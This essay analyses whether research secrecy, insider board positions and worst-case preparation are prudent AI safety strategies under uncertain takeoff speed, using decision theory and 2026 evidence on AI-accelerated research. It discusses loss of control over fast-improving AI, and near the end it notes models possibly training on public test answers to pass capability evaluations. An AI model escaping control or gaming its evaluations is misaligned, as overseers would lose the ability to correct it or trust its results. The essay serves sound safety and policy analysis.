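# Secrecy, preparedness and insider positions as AI safety strategies: the case that they are prudent when takeoff speed is uncertain

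## What the dispute is about and why critics call the planning self-defeating

In AI safety, *takeoff* is the transition from AI that roughly matches people across a wide range of tasks to AI that far exceeds them at almost all of those tasks. Researchers disagree about how long it would take. A fast takeoff would last days to months, too short for governments and other institutions to respond while it happens. A gradual takeoff would last years, and people outside the laboratories would see the intermediate steps.

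The dispute is about three practices adopted by some people who take a fast takeoff seriously. The first is research secrecy, in which a group that finds a better way to train AI systems tells nobody outside the group. The second is taking insider positions, in which a researcher who fears the technology accepts a job or a board seat at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) to have a say in whether the company releases a model. The third is worst-case preparation, in which a team spends years on ways to control an AI that surpasses its makers' abilities within a week, even though the team thinks a slower course is more likely. Critics say that people who plan this way help bring about the race they fear. They call such plans self-defeating, meaning that adopting one makes the outcome it guards against more likely or worse.

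The planners have sometimes spelled out the connection with takeoff speed. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to his colleagues about a "hard takeoff", an older term for a fast one. He argued that if this happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to its goal, though he thought sharing was right for the time being, partly because it attracted recruits. Elon Musk, another co-founder, replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) quoted the passage about becoming less open when it answered a lawsuit by Musk, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains the whole message.

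### What the speed of takeoff changes

Writers use "fast" and "slow" takeoff to mean different things. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a short note for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, define a fast takeoff as one that lasts months, weeks or days, and a slow one as one that lasts years or decades. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth instead. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* compares his definition with others. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be startling to live through. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the word "slow", roughly because a smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time than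 an abrupt one, so "gradual" is the safer word.

Progress at a steady rate can also have sudden effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this in support of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the fast view. It describes a hypothetical AI whose ability, measured in IQ points, triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

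Nobody has good numbers for how likely a fast takeoff is. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the growth of a system's intelligence as a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6* summarizes as

$$\text{growth in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise during takeoff and recalcitrance to fall, and concludes that a fast or medium takeoff is likely. But AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that large sudden jumps are rare in the history of technology, so anyone who expects one with AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth) needs a special reason. Christiano, the leading gradualist, still gave a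 fast takeoff about one chance in three. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, put about 10% on a takeoff of under three months, 25% on under a year and 50% on under three years, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. He measures takeoff from an earlier point than most, when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks. His figures are several years old, and he said at the time that they were not robust. Still, these estimates show that informed people have given substantial probability to both fast and slower takeoffs.

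The planning depends on takeoff speed because speed determines how much warning there would be, how much time people would have to respond, and how many developers would matter. In a gradual takeoff, people can see that something enormous is happening before the danger peaks. Researchers can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments have time to act. Cotton-Barratt and Ord guess that safety work would become several times more valuable once researchers knew what sort of system they faced, and that public alarm might bring in hundreds of times as much work as people had done before. Competitors would also have time to catch up, so several developers would matter. In a fast takeoff, most of the safety work has to exist before the system does, and whoever has the first system may have no rival. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that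 institutions built for slower change will not have time for long deliberation or trial and error, so preparation has to come early.

### The critics' argument

The charge runs in four steps:

1. Belief in a fast takeoff makes being first, or close to first, seem decisive.
2. Acting on that belief adds money, talent and suspicion to a race.
3. The race shortens the time for safety work.
4. So the plan worsens what it guards against.

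Step 1 depends mostly on how a developer's lead compares with the length of takeoff. A developer six months ahead of its rivals would go through a three-week takeoff alone, but in a five-year takeoff the same lead would be a modest commercial advantage. But people can want to be first without any view about speed. When Sam Altman proposed an AI project to Elon Musk in May 2015, in one of the exchanges that led to OpenAI, he argued that AI was almost certainly unstoppable and that someone other than Google had better build it first, without mentioning takeoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge step 1 on other grounds in *Against racing to AGI*, where they doubt that the winner of a race would dominate the losers at all.

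Step 2 covers different things. An insider who does good work for a frontier developer adds talent to the race. A small research group that keeps its results to itself adds no talent and little money, but it may add suspicion, since outsiders must guess at what it has. That suspicion can reinforce itself by fueling the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which in turn makes robust public debate about the risks harder.

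For step 3, the critics point to incentives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects a race to hinder cooperation on safety research between the United States and China, and to tempt programmers to loosen restraints. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds a political reason. Officials and AI firms cite a race with China as a reason not to regulate, as Senator Ted Cruz did when he announced a 2025 hearing on winning the AI race, so talk of a race can lead to fewer safety rules as well as less time. These are reasons to expect less safety work under competition, but they don't establish how much less.

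There is also a serious argument for hurrying. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case that a gradual takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, and that a year during takeoff is worth more to safety researchers than a year before it. A common reason for the first claim is that early progress would have to wait for people to build more chips, whereas if the key ideas arrive late, a huge stock of chips will already be available to run them. Someone who accepts both claims can agree that a race brings AGI sooner but deny that it reduces the time most useful for safety research. Whether hurrying helps then depends on how much more valuable the years during takeoff are, and a developer in a hurry is not an impartial judge of that.

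### The Manhattan Trap

The most careful argument of this kind is about states. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the proposal that the United States should race to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The title refers to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb, and to a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation that Congress fund a similar programme for AGI. Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions a supporter of the race has to make and ask what else follows from them. They do not try to show that superintelligence is near or that it would escape control.

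The supporter has to assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this, and put their own survival first. The advantage would be decisive only if takeoff were extremely rapid and also undermined nuclear deterrence. If capability grew gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity, or see the outcome coming and interfere in time.

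If all that is right, racing looks dangerous at every stage. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is complete. It would hold back only if it did not know what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if it thought it could win. If it did not know the stakes, there would be no race to win. Secrecy is unlikely, given the power, construction and staff the project needs. If the rival thought it could win, the race would be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Espionage makes the leader's position worse, because a rival that can steal the work keeps pace, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

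The second danger is loss of control. A system able to overwhelm the world's armed forces is the worst system to lose control of, and the rapid leap that gives it that power also leaves the least time to develop new methods of control. A race adds pressure to move people and computing power from control research to capabilities. Even a project that avoided both dangers would give a small group a decisive advantage over its fellow citizens as well as over foreign powers, which is hard to reconcile with defending liberal democracy as a reason for racing.

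Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other shows restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. People often assume that the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race; if only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let $q$ be the probability that the other side holds back. Restraint is then worth $10q$ on average, and racing is worth $2q + (1-q)$, or $1+q$, so restraint is better whenever $q$ is above one ninth. A state that is only 15% confident that its rival will hold back should therefore still hold back. These payoffs show the structure of the dilemma and are not estimates, but they help explain why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement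 could work with far from perfect verification. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could move countries towards a moratorium.

Katzke and Futerman do not say how much of their argument applies to companies and research groups, and the answer differs from one danger to the next. Loss of control applies fully, because it depends on how fast the system improves and not on who owns it. The pressure to cut safety work also applies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats corporate and military competition together, as pressures that serve each competitor's short-term interest and leave everyone worse off. The concentration of power applies too, although a company's leaders may not see their own power as a drawback. The danger of war mostly does not apply, because companies do not go to war with their competitors, so a company that races alone gives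 up much less than a state would.

That last difference changes the game. If the lone racer's payoff rises from 2 to 12, as it might for a company that expects to own an enormous market, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Companies may therefore be in the prisoner's dilemma that Katzke and Futerman say states are not in. There are also more companies than states, and when many can act, the least cautious one may determine the outcome. But companies in one country, unlike states, have a government that can bind them all at once, unless talk of a foreign race has persuaded it to leave them alone.

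The model in *The Manhattan Trap* fits a small research group even less well. Such a group lacks the data centres to race, so the paper's argument counts against it only to the extent that its ideas or people end up with someone who can.

### Three charges under one name

"Self-defeating" covers at least two different accusations, and critics often add one that does not fit the word. Some arithmetic helps to keep them apart. Let $p$ be the chance that takeoff is fast, $f$ the chance of catastrophe if it is fast, and $g$ the chance of catastrophe if it is gradual. The overall risk is

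$$pf + (1-p)g$$

With invented figures of 10% for $p$, 50% for $f$ and 10% for $g$, the overall risk is 14%. A team that prepares for a fast takeoff and cuts $f$ to 40% lowers the overall risk to 13%.

**The plan makes a fast takeoff more likely.** Suppose the team's activity also raises $p$ to 15%. The total is now 14.5%, worse than if the team had done nothing; the break-even value of $p$ is a little over 13%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe how this could happen. Safety researchers warn about AI that improves itself recursively, each version designing a better one. The warning draws attention to the method, and somebody who might have built something else decides to try it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this "self-defeating", though they were sympathetic to technical work on fast takeoff and thought it sensible.

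**The plan makes a fast takeoff more dangerous.** Here $p$ stays at 10%, but the race adds more danger than the preparation removes, so $f$ ends up at 55% instead of 40%. The total is again 14.5%. This accusation is the closest to the one in *The Manhattan Trap*, and the hardest to answer for anyone whose work speeds up a frontier developer.

**The plan wastes effort if takeoff is gradual.** Suppose the same people had worked on the gradual case and cut $g$ from 10% to 8%. The total would be 12.2%, lower than the 13% they achieved. This objection is about priorities, and it is stronger the more confident one is that takeoff will be gradual. It doesn't show that the plan is self-defeating, because the team did reduce the danger it cared about. The Astral Codex Ten essay similarly advises that the slower the takeoff one expects, the less one should try to settle every technical detail in advance,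 and the more one should build the capacity to steer governments and companies.

The charges do not all apply to the same people. A team that quietly studies how to control a fast-improving system is open mainly to the complaint about waste. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that few people would have time to work on the problem in a fast takeoff, so each early contribution counts for more. They argue that technical researchers may reasonably assume a fast takeoff when choosing problems, but that it is a mistake to assume one when choosing a strategic direction, because strategy can change its probability. Unlike these researchers, a founder or lobbyist therefore cannot treat $p$ as fixed.

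Safety researchers had argued against building AI that copies the structure of the brain, because it would be opaque and hard to control. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that perhaps one should prefer it after all, since an opaque system might also be worse at rapidly improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

### What each defense denies

People who defend the planning have four replies, and they do not all dispute the same step.

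| Defense | What its supporters claim | The step they deny |
|---|---|---|
| The secrecy defense | Withholding methods and results slows the spread of dangerous capabilities | Step 2: secrecy takes more out of the race than it puts in |
| The insider defense | Insiders gain leverage at decisive moments, and can use it to protect safety work | Step 3: a race need not shorten the time for safety where insiders can slow a decision |
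| The inevitability defense | The race would have happened anyway | Step 2: the money and talent would have come without the planners, so the plan added little |
| The worst-case defense | Preparing for the worst is rational when nobody can rule it out | Step 4: some added danger does not condemn a plan that protects against the worst possibility |

*Leverage* here means the difference a person makes to a decision, compared with what would have happened without them. The inevitability defense depends on the same counterfactual comparison, which makes it hard for one person to use both replies. It is hard to see how one board member or safety team could slow a race that would have run at the same speed whatever anyone did. And if individuals can change what a frontier developer does, the people who helped found and staff the developers may have changed something too. The secrecy defense has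 a similar difficulty, because secrecy is useful only if rivals would otherwise move faster, which means that the pace of the race depends on what particular groups do. A defender can avoid the conflict by making a narrower claim, for example that nobody could have prevented the race but a few people could still delay a particular release by six months. The defender would then need evidence about that delay, which a general claim about inevitability does not provide.

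None of the four defenses denies step 1. The worst-case defense comes closest, because its supporters need not believe in a fast takeoff as long as they can't dismiss it. Someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance may study it without ever concluding that she must get there first. How much of her effort that chance deserves depends partly on whether she should weigh the possibilities by their probability or guard mainly against the worst.

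### Prudent when chosen, successful afterwards

Critics and defenders often fail to address each other's arguments because some are judging whether a plan was prudent and others whether it succeeded. Either can be true without the other. A plan was prudent if it was reasonable given the evidence and options people had when they chose it. It succeeded if things turned out better than they would have without it.

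An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows the difference between a reasonable choice and a successful one. The United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and is 90% confident that it can control the result, which leaves a 10% chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, and it considers any outcome of that as bad as the disaster. A state that cares only about its own survival will compare 10% with 20% and go ahead. If it then loses control, the plan has failed disastrously, but the choice was still reasonable given its beliefs and values. If it holds back and China never builds superintelligence, it has succeeded even though holding back looked wrong given those same beliefs.

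The critics' strongest objection is to the 20% figure. It is supposed to describe what China does if America holds back, but that may depend on whether America does so silently or under an agreement with inspections. If an agreement would bring the figure below 10%, restraint is the better choice by the same calculation, and a planner who never considered an agreement was careless even on her own terms. She may also be wrong to think there is a race at all.

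So whether a plan is prudent depends partly on its foreseeable effects on rivals. A researcher might take a job at a frontier developer after seriously considering what the work would add to the race, and the company might later cut its safety testing for reasons nobody could have predicted. The plan would have failed, but the choice may still have been good. If the researcher had never considered the race, the choice would have been poor even if the company behaved well.

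## Planning for the worst case and planning for the expected case

The worst-case defense depends on a view about how to choose when nobody knows the odds. Its supporters say that if a fast takeoff is possible, and would be much more dangerous than a gradual one, people should pick the plan that does best in a fast takeoff. Statisticians and economists have argued about this way of choosing since the 1940s and have developed alternatives that lead to different choices from the same facts.

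An invented example shows where worst-case and expected-case planning differ. A group is choosing among three plans. Plan A is secret and relies on insiders at a frontier developer. Plan B is open and relies on a coalition of researchers, companies and governments. Plan C is open work plus modest preparation for a fast takeoff, such as emergency procedures agreed in advance. The group guesses the chance of a good outcome under each plan and estimates a 40% chance of a fast takeoff.

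| Plan | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is gradual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: secret, insider-led | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| B: open, coalition-based | 5% | 60% | 38% |
| C: open, with cheap preparation | 20% | 58% | 42.8% |

### Four ways to choose

A planner who follows *maximin* picks the plan whose worst result is best. The statistician Abraham Wald set out the idea in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), where he treated a statistician's problem as a game against nature. He thought the rule reasonable when the statistician has no probabilities to work with. All three plans do worst in a fast takeoff, so the maximin planner compares 25%, 5% and 20%, and picks A.

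The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known objection to maximin in 1975. A New Yorker who followed it would turn down a good job in Chicago for a dull one at home, because the flight to Chicago carries a tiny risk of death. The objection also applies to takeoff. Suppose a further plan has a 26% chance of success at any speed. The maximin planner would prefer it to A even if the chance of a fast takeoff were one in a million, although it gives up 24 percentage points in a gradual takeoff.

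An *expected-value* planner multiplies each result by its probability and adds up. The method is as old as the mathematics of gambling. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern foundation in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), where they showed that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency acts as if she were maximizing an average. At 40% she picks C. If $p$ is the chance of a fast takeoff, the averages in percent are

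$$A = 50 - 25p, \qquad B = 60 - 55p, \qquad C = 58 - 38p$$

B is best when $p$ is below about 12%, C is best from there to about 62%, and A is best above that. If C were not available, A would beat B only when $p$ was above one third. The main objection is that the planner needs a value for $p$ but may have only a hunch, since the event has no precedent, and the calculation can then look much more exact than it is.

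Leonard Savage, writing about Wald's work in 1951, thought maximin far too pessimistic. He instead compared each plan's result with the best that any available plan would have achieved in the same circumstances. The shortfall is the *regret*, and a planner who follows *minimax regret* picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In a fast takeoff, the regret is 0 points for A, 20 for B and 5 for C. In a gradual takeoff, it is 10 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. The largest regrets are 10, 20 and 5, so the planner picks C.

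Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that when plans are ranked by their largest regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse the order of the others. Suppose we add a reckless plan D, with no chance of success in a fast takeoff and a 72% chance in a gradual one. The planner rejects D because its largest regret is 25. But D raises A's regret in a gradual takeoff to 22, while B's largest regret is still 20. The planner therefore switches from A to B, although neither plan has changed.

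Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described *robust decision-making* in their RAND Corporation book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They designed it for *deep uncertainty*, where people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how probable its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. An analyst tests each plan in a very large number of simulated futures, finds the ones where it fails, revises the plan to deal with them, and repeats. The goal is a plan that does acceptably well across the whole range, even if it is never the best. C looks like a product of this method, as if someone noticed that B fails badly in a fast takeoff and revised it to fix that.

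The difficulty is deciding what "acceptably" means. If an acceptable plan needs a 20% chance of success in a fast takeoff and 55% in a gradual one, only C qualifies, but if it needs 25% and 50%, only A does. The choice of standard can therefore depend on an unstated judgment about how likely each kind of takeoff is. Still, some people in AI strategy support this approach. In *Import AI 473*, Jack Clark summarizes a RAND paper on the United States and superintelligence that recommends spending money now to keep options open because nobody knows which strategy is best.

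### When the plan changes the odds

All these calculations treat the chance of a fast takeoff as something the plan cannot affect, which is exactly what the critics deny. Suppose that A feeds a race and so makes a fast takeoff more likely. A's average falls by a quarter of a point for each percentage point of added probability. After 8 points it has dropped from 40% to 38%, level with B, and any further rise puts it below B. (It was behind C from the start.)

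The maximin planner still picks A, because its worst result is still a 25% chance of a good outcome. She would pick it even if adopting it made a fast takeoff certain. The group would then have that 25% chance, whereas B would have given it 38% and C 42.8%.

The central weakness of the worst-case defense is that a planner who ignores probabilities can't take into account the critics' most distinctive charge, that these strategies are self-defeating. A defender who appeals to maximin has adopted a rule under which no answer to that charge could change her decision, so her appeal doesn't show that the charge is too small to matter.

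This weakness is limited to the objection that a plan makes the worst case more likely. Maximin does account for a plan that makes the worst case more dangerous, because if A does this to a fast takeoff, the 25% falls, and once it is below 20% the maximin planner switches to C.

Nor does every rule without probabilities have this blind spot. The usual theory assumes that the possible states of the world do not depend on what the planner does. When they do, she can describe them more finely:

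| Plan | Fast under any plan | Fast only under A | Gradual under any plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| B | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 58% | 58% |

Maximin gives the same answer as before, since the lowest figures are still 25%, 5% and 20%. The regret ranking changes, because in the middle column A produces 25% where B would have produced 60%, a regret of 35 points. A therefore falls from above B to well below it, though C remains the choice. So a planner with no probabilities can take self-defeat into account by comparing regrets, but not by using maximin.

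The defender's best reply is that the effect is usually small. How fast AI improves depends on the supply of chips, on how quickly research problems get harder, and on the decisions of many companies. A small research team might move the chance of a fast takeoff by half a point, which would cost plan A an eighth of a point on average. Ignoring that does little harm. If $p$ is the chance before anyone adopts A, then A stays ahead of B as long as it raises that chance by less than

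$$1.2p - 0.4$$

That allows 2 points when $p$ is 35%, 8 when it is 40% and 20 when it is 50%. The more likely a fast takeoff already is, the more self-defeating plan A can be before plan B becomes the better choice.

This reply works much better for a small research team than for the founders of a frontier developer. It also depends on probabilities, which maximin ignores, so anyone who relies on it has given up maximin.

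She can still be cautious. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who can give a range of probabilities but not a single figure. The planner calculates each plan's average at every probability in the range and judges the plan by its lowest average. If the range runs from 10% to 70%, the lowest averages are 32.5% for A, 21.5% for B and 31.4% for C, so A is best. But if adopting A would raise the top of its own range to 78%, its lowest average falls to 30.5% and C is best. I think this is the strongest form of the worst-case defense, because a cautious planner can use it and still has to count how her plan changes the odds.

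### The argument from leverage

Once probabilities are back, there is a better argument for preparing for an unlikely fast takeoff: people should work on the scenarios where extra effort changes most. Let $\Delta_f$ be the amount by which a team can cut the risk of catastrophe if takeoff is fast, and $\Delta_g$ the amount if it is gradual. Work on the fast case is worth more when

$$p\,\Delta_f > (1-p)\,\Delta_g$$

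Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fast takeoff has a 10% chance and that the team could cut the risk by 2 points if it happened. In a gradual takeoff, the team could cut the risk by only a tenth of a point, because thousands of other people would be working on the same problems by then. Weighted by probability, the fast-case work cuts the risk by 0.2 points and the gradual-case work by 0.09. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, the two kinds of work break even when the team can cut the risk nine times as much in the fast case as in the gradual one. If the chance is one in three, it needs to cut the risk only twice as much. Cotton-Barratt and Ord used the same expected-value reasoning to defend technical work on fast takeoff, and it doesn't require accepting maximin.

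The 2 points are only the team's estimate of its own importance. In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described a general reason to doubt such estimates, which they called the optimizer's curse. When people compare many uncertain estimates and choose the highest, that estimate is probably high partly because of error, and the result tends to disappoint them. Estimates about a scenario that nobody has seen are especially prone to this. If the true figure were half a point, the fast-case work would be worth 0.05 points and the team would have chosen wrongly.

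A scenario may also be neglected for a good reason, perhaps because other researchers looked at it and concluded that nobody could do much useful work before seeing the system. Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves guess that safety work becomes several times more valuable once researchers know what they face, which gives this objection some force.

Secret, insider-led plans also need several things to go right together. If takeoff has a one-in-ten chance of being fast, the secret a one-in-three chance of holding, and the insider a one-in-three chance of having any say at the critical moment, the plan matters in about one case in ninety. To be worthwhile, it would have to make an enormous difference in that case. The argument therefore justifies a few research teams much better than it justifies a whole strategy built around a fast takeoff.

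### How likely a fast takeoff looked in late 2026

Most of the recent evidence concerns a feedback loop in which AI systems help with AI research and the research produces better AI systems. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps speeding up even with no additional people or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong it would have to be. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and arrived at the condition

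$$r \times e \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. They put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 is the number of index points developers gain when their algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The proportional increase in research effort from a model that is one point better, $e$, therefore has to exceed about 15%.

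Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate $e$ at 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very probably too high, but they also think the return has been rising, so an average over the period may understate the current return.

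They give several reasons why an acceleration might not last. Experiments need computing power, data may run short, and some things have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast. AI might also get much better at research tasks with easily checked answers without improving as much at other things. In a research note for METR (2026), an independent organization that assesses AI risk, two of the nine authors did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

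Better evidence has since come from inside a company. Anthropic has set a threshold for when AI is dramatically accelerating its progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company will count it as met when capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached this point, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

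In November, METR challenged that finding in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not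 take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. Even if the secrecy has that effect, it makes the probability of a fast takeoff harder for everyone else to estimate.

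If going from human-level AI to something far more capable would have taken three years, doubling the pace of progress would cut that to eighteen months, which is not a fast takeoff. Cutting it to three months would require a twelvefold speed-up, so the important question is whether the acceleration compounds.

Cotra thinks it could, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She reasons that researchers improve algorithms, but capability also depends on training compute, so for overall progress to double, algorithms probably have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if labor and experiments matter about equally, their labor has to become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to roughly tenfold because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff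 estimated their own productivity gain at about twelvefold.

The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. If it takes a tenfold increase in labor to double the pace, adding labor has a weak effect. In her simple model, algorithms would improve ten times as fast only after a hundredfold increase in labor, even without accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. The pace therefore depends on how quickly AI can supply such increases, and nobody outside the companies has good data on that.

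Theoretical work is divided as well. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated fully automated software research with a little automation in other fields, and growth became infinite within six years. Such growth is mathematically explosive, but much of it could be gradual in calendar time. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent models imply. It requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, and a developer that needs weeks to train and test each new model is far from that.

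Some economists and technologists doubt that an intelligence explosion is close. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the writer Ramez Naam's September argument that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability yields less than the last, and that there is no sign of acceleration yet. The last claim now looks the weakest. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and METR's report added evidence from unreleased models. The argument from diminishing returns is still serious.

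Concern about a fast takeoff also extends well beyond the people who first planned for it. In September, more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, published a paper on what might happen if automated AI research set off an intelligence explosion. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* reports that they define such an explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They think software alone could drive one, and that it may be too late to act once it begins.

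The researchers treat an intelligence explosion as possible but not certain. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that their paper lists hardware limits, the difficulty of fully automating research and diminishing returns as things that could slow or prevent one. They want governments to have contingency plans ready, which is worst-case preparation by public means. Their involvement also weakens one premise of the leverage argument, because the scenario is less neglected now that it occupies OpenAI's chief scientist.

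Forecasts are hard to combine because the forecasters answered different questions. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, which the Future of Life Institute cites, 53% thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The survey defined this as progress becoming more than ten times faster over less than five years, which could still describe a gradual takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, but that forecast is about automation, not the speed of progress afterwards.

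It is clearer that forecasts have recently shifted toward faster progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Christiano's view has shifted too. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In lectures two months later (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he expected much faster gains within a year or two, but did not say that takeoff would last only days to months.

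This evidence doesn't establish a probability for a fast takeoff in the strict sense. The older estimates, Davidson's 10% for under three months and Christiano's one in three on his own definition, now look more likely to be too low than too high. A planner in late 2026 could defend any figure from about a tenth to a half. With the invented payoffs, C is the best plan across almost all of that range, while A and B swap rank in the middle of it. Evidence this uncertain can justify preparing for a fast takeoff, but justifying secrecy or insider positions as ways to prepare requires separate evidence that they work.

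## Whether preparation for a sudden capability jump can be public

Preparing for a fast takeoff and keeping the preparations secret are separate choices. Plan C in the invented example above combined open work with emergency procedures agreed in advance. Whether a real developer could do the same depends on how much of a contingency plan stops working once outsiders can read it. The optimistic answer is that only a small part does. There is now some evidence to test this, because three leading developers have published plans, and in 2026 one of them had to use its plan and another withdrew its best-known promise.

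### The parts of a plan

A contingency plan has to settle at least six matters, and the case for publishing differs from one to the next.

| Part of the plan | What publication gains | What publication costs | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs and thresholds | Outsiders can ask whether the developer has crossed one | Developers can tune their models to the tests | The test questions |
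| Who decides | People know whom to hold responsible | Named officials may face pressure | Contact details |
| What stops | Rivals can match the pause, and staff can object if it doesn't happen | Rivals learn when they could overtake | Which machines and projects stop first |
| Whom to notify | Officials can prepare to receive a warning | Very little | Phone numbers and codes |
| Security measures | Experts can point out gaps | Attackers learn what they have to get around | Network layouts, detection rules, unrepaired flaws |
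| Exercises | Outsiders learn whether the plan works | Failures show attackers where to look | The scenario beforehand, and weaknesses until someone fixes them |

A developer can safely publish the definition of a dangerous capability threshold, but not the test for it. Attackers gain nothing from learning that a model is considered dangerous once it can break into well-defended systems without human help. But if the test questions are public, later models may have trained on the answers. OpenAI suspected this had happened in 2026, when its model Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so it built an internal version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

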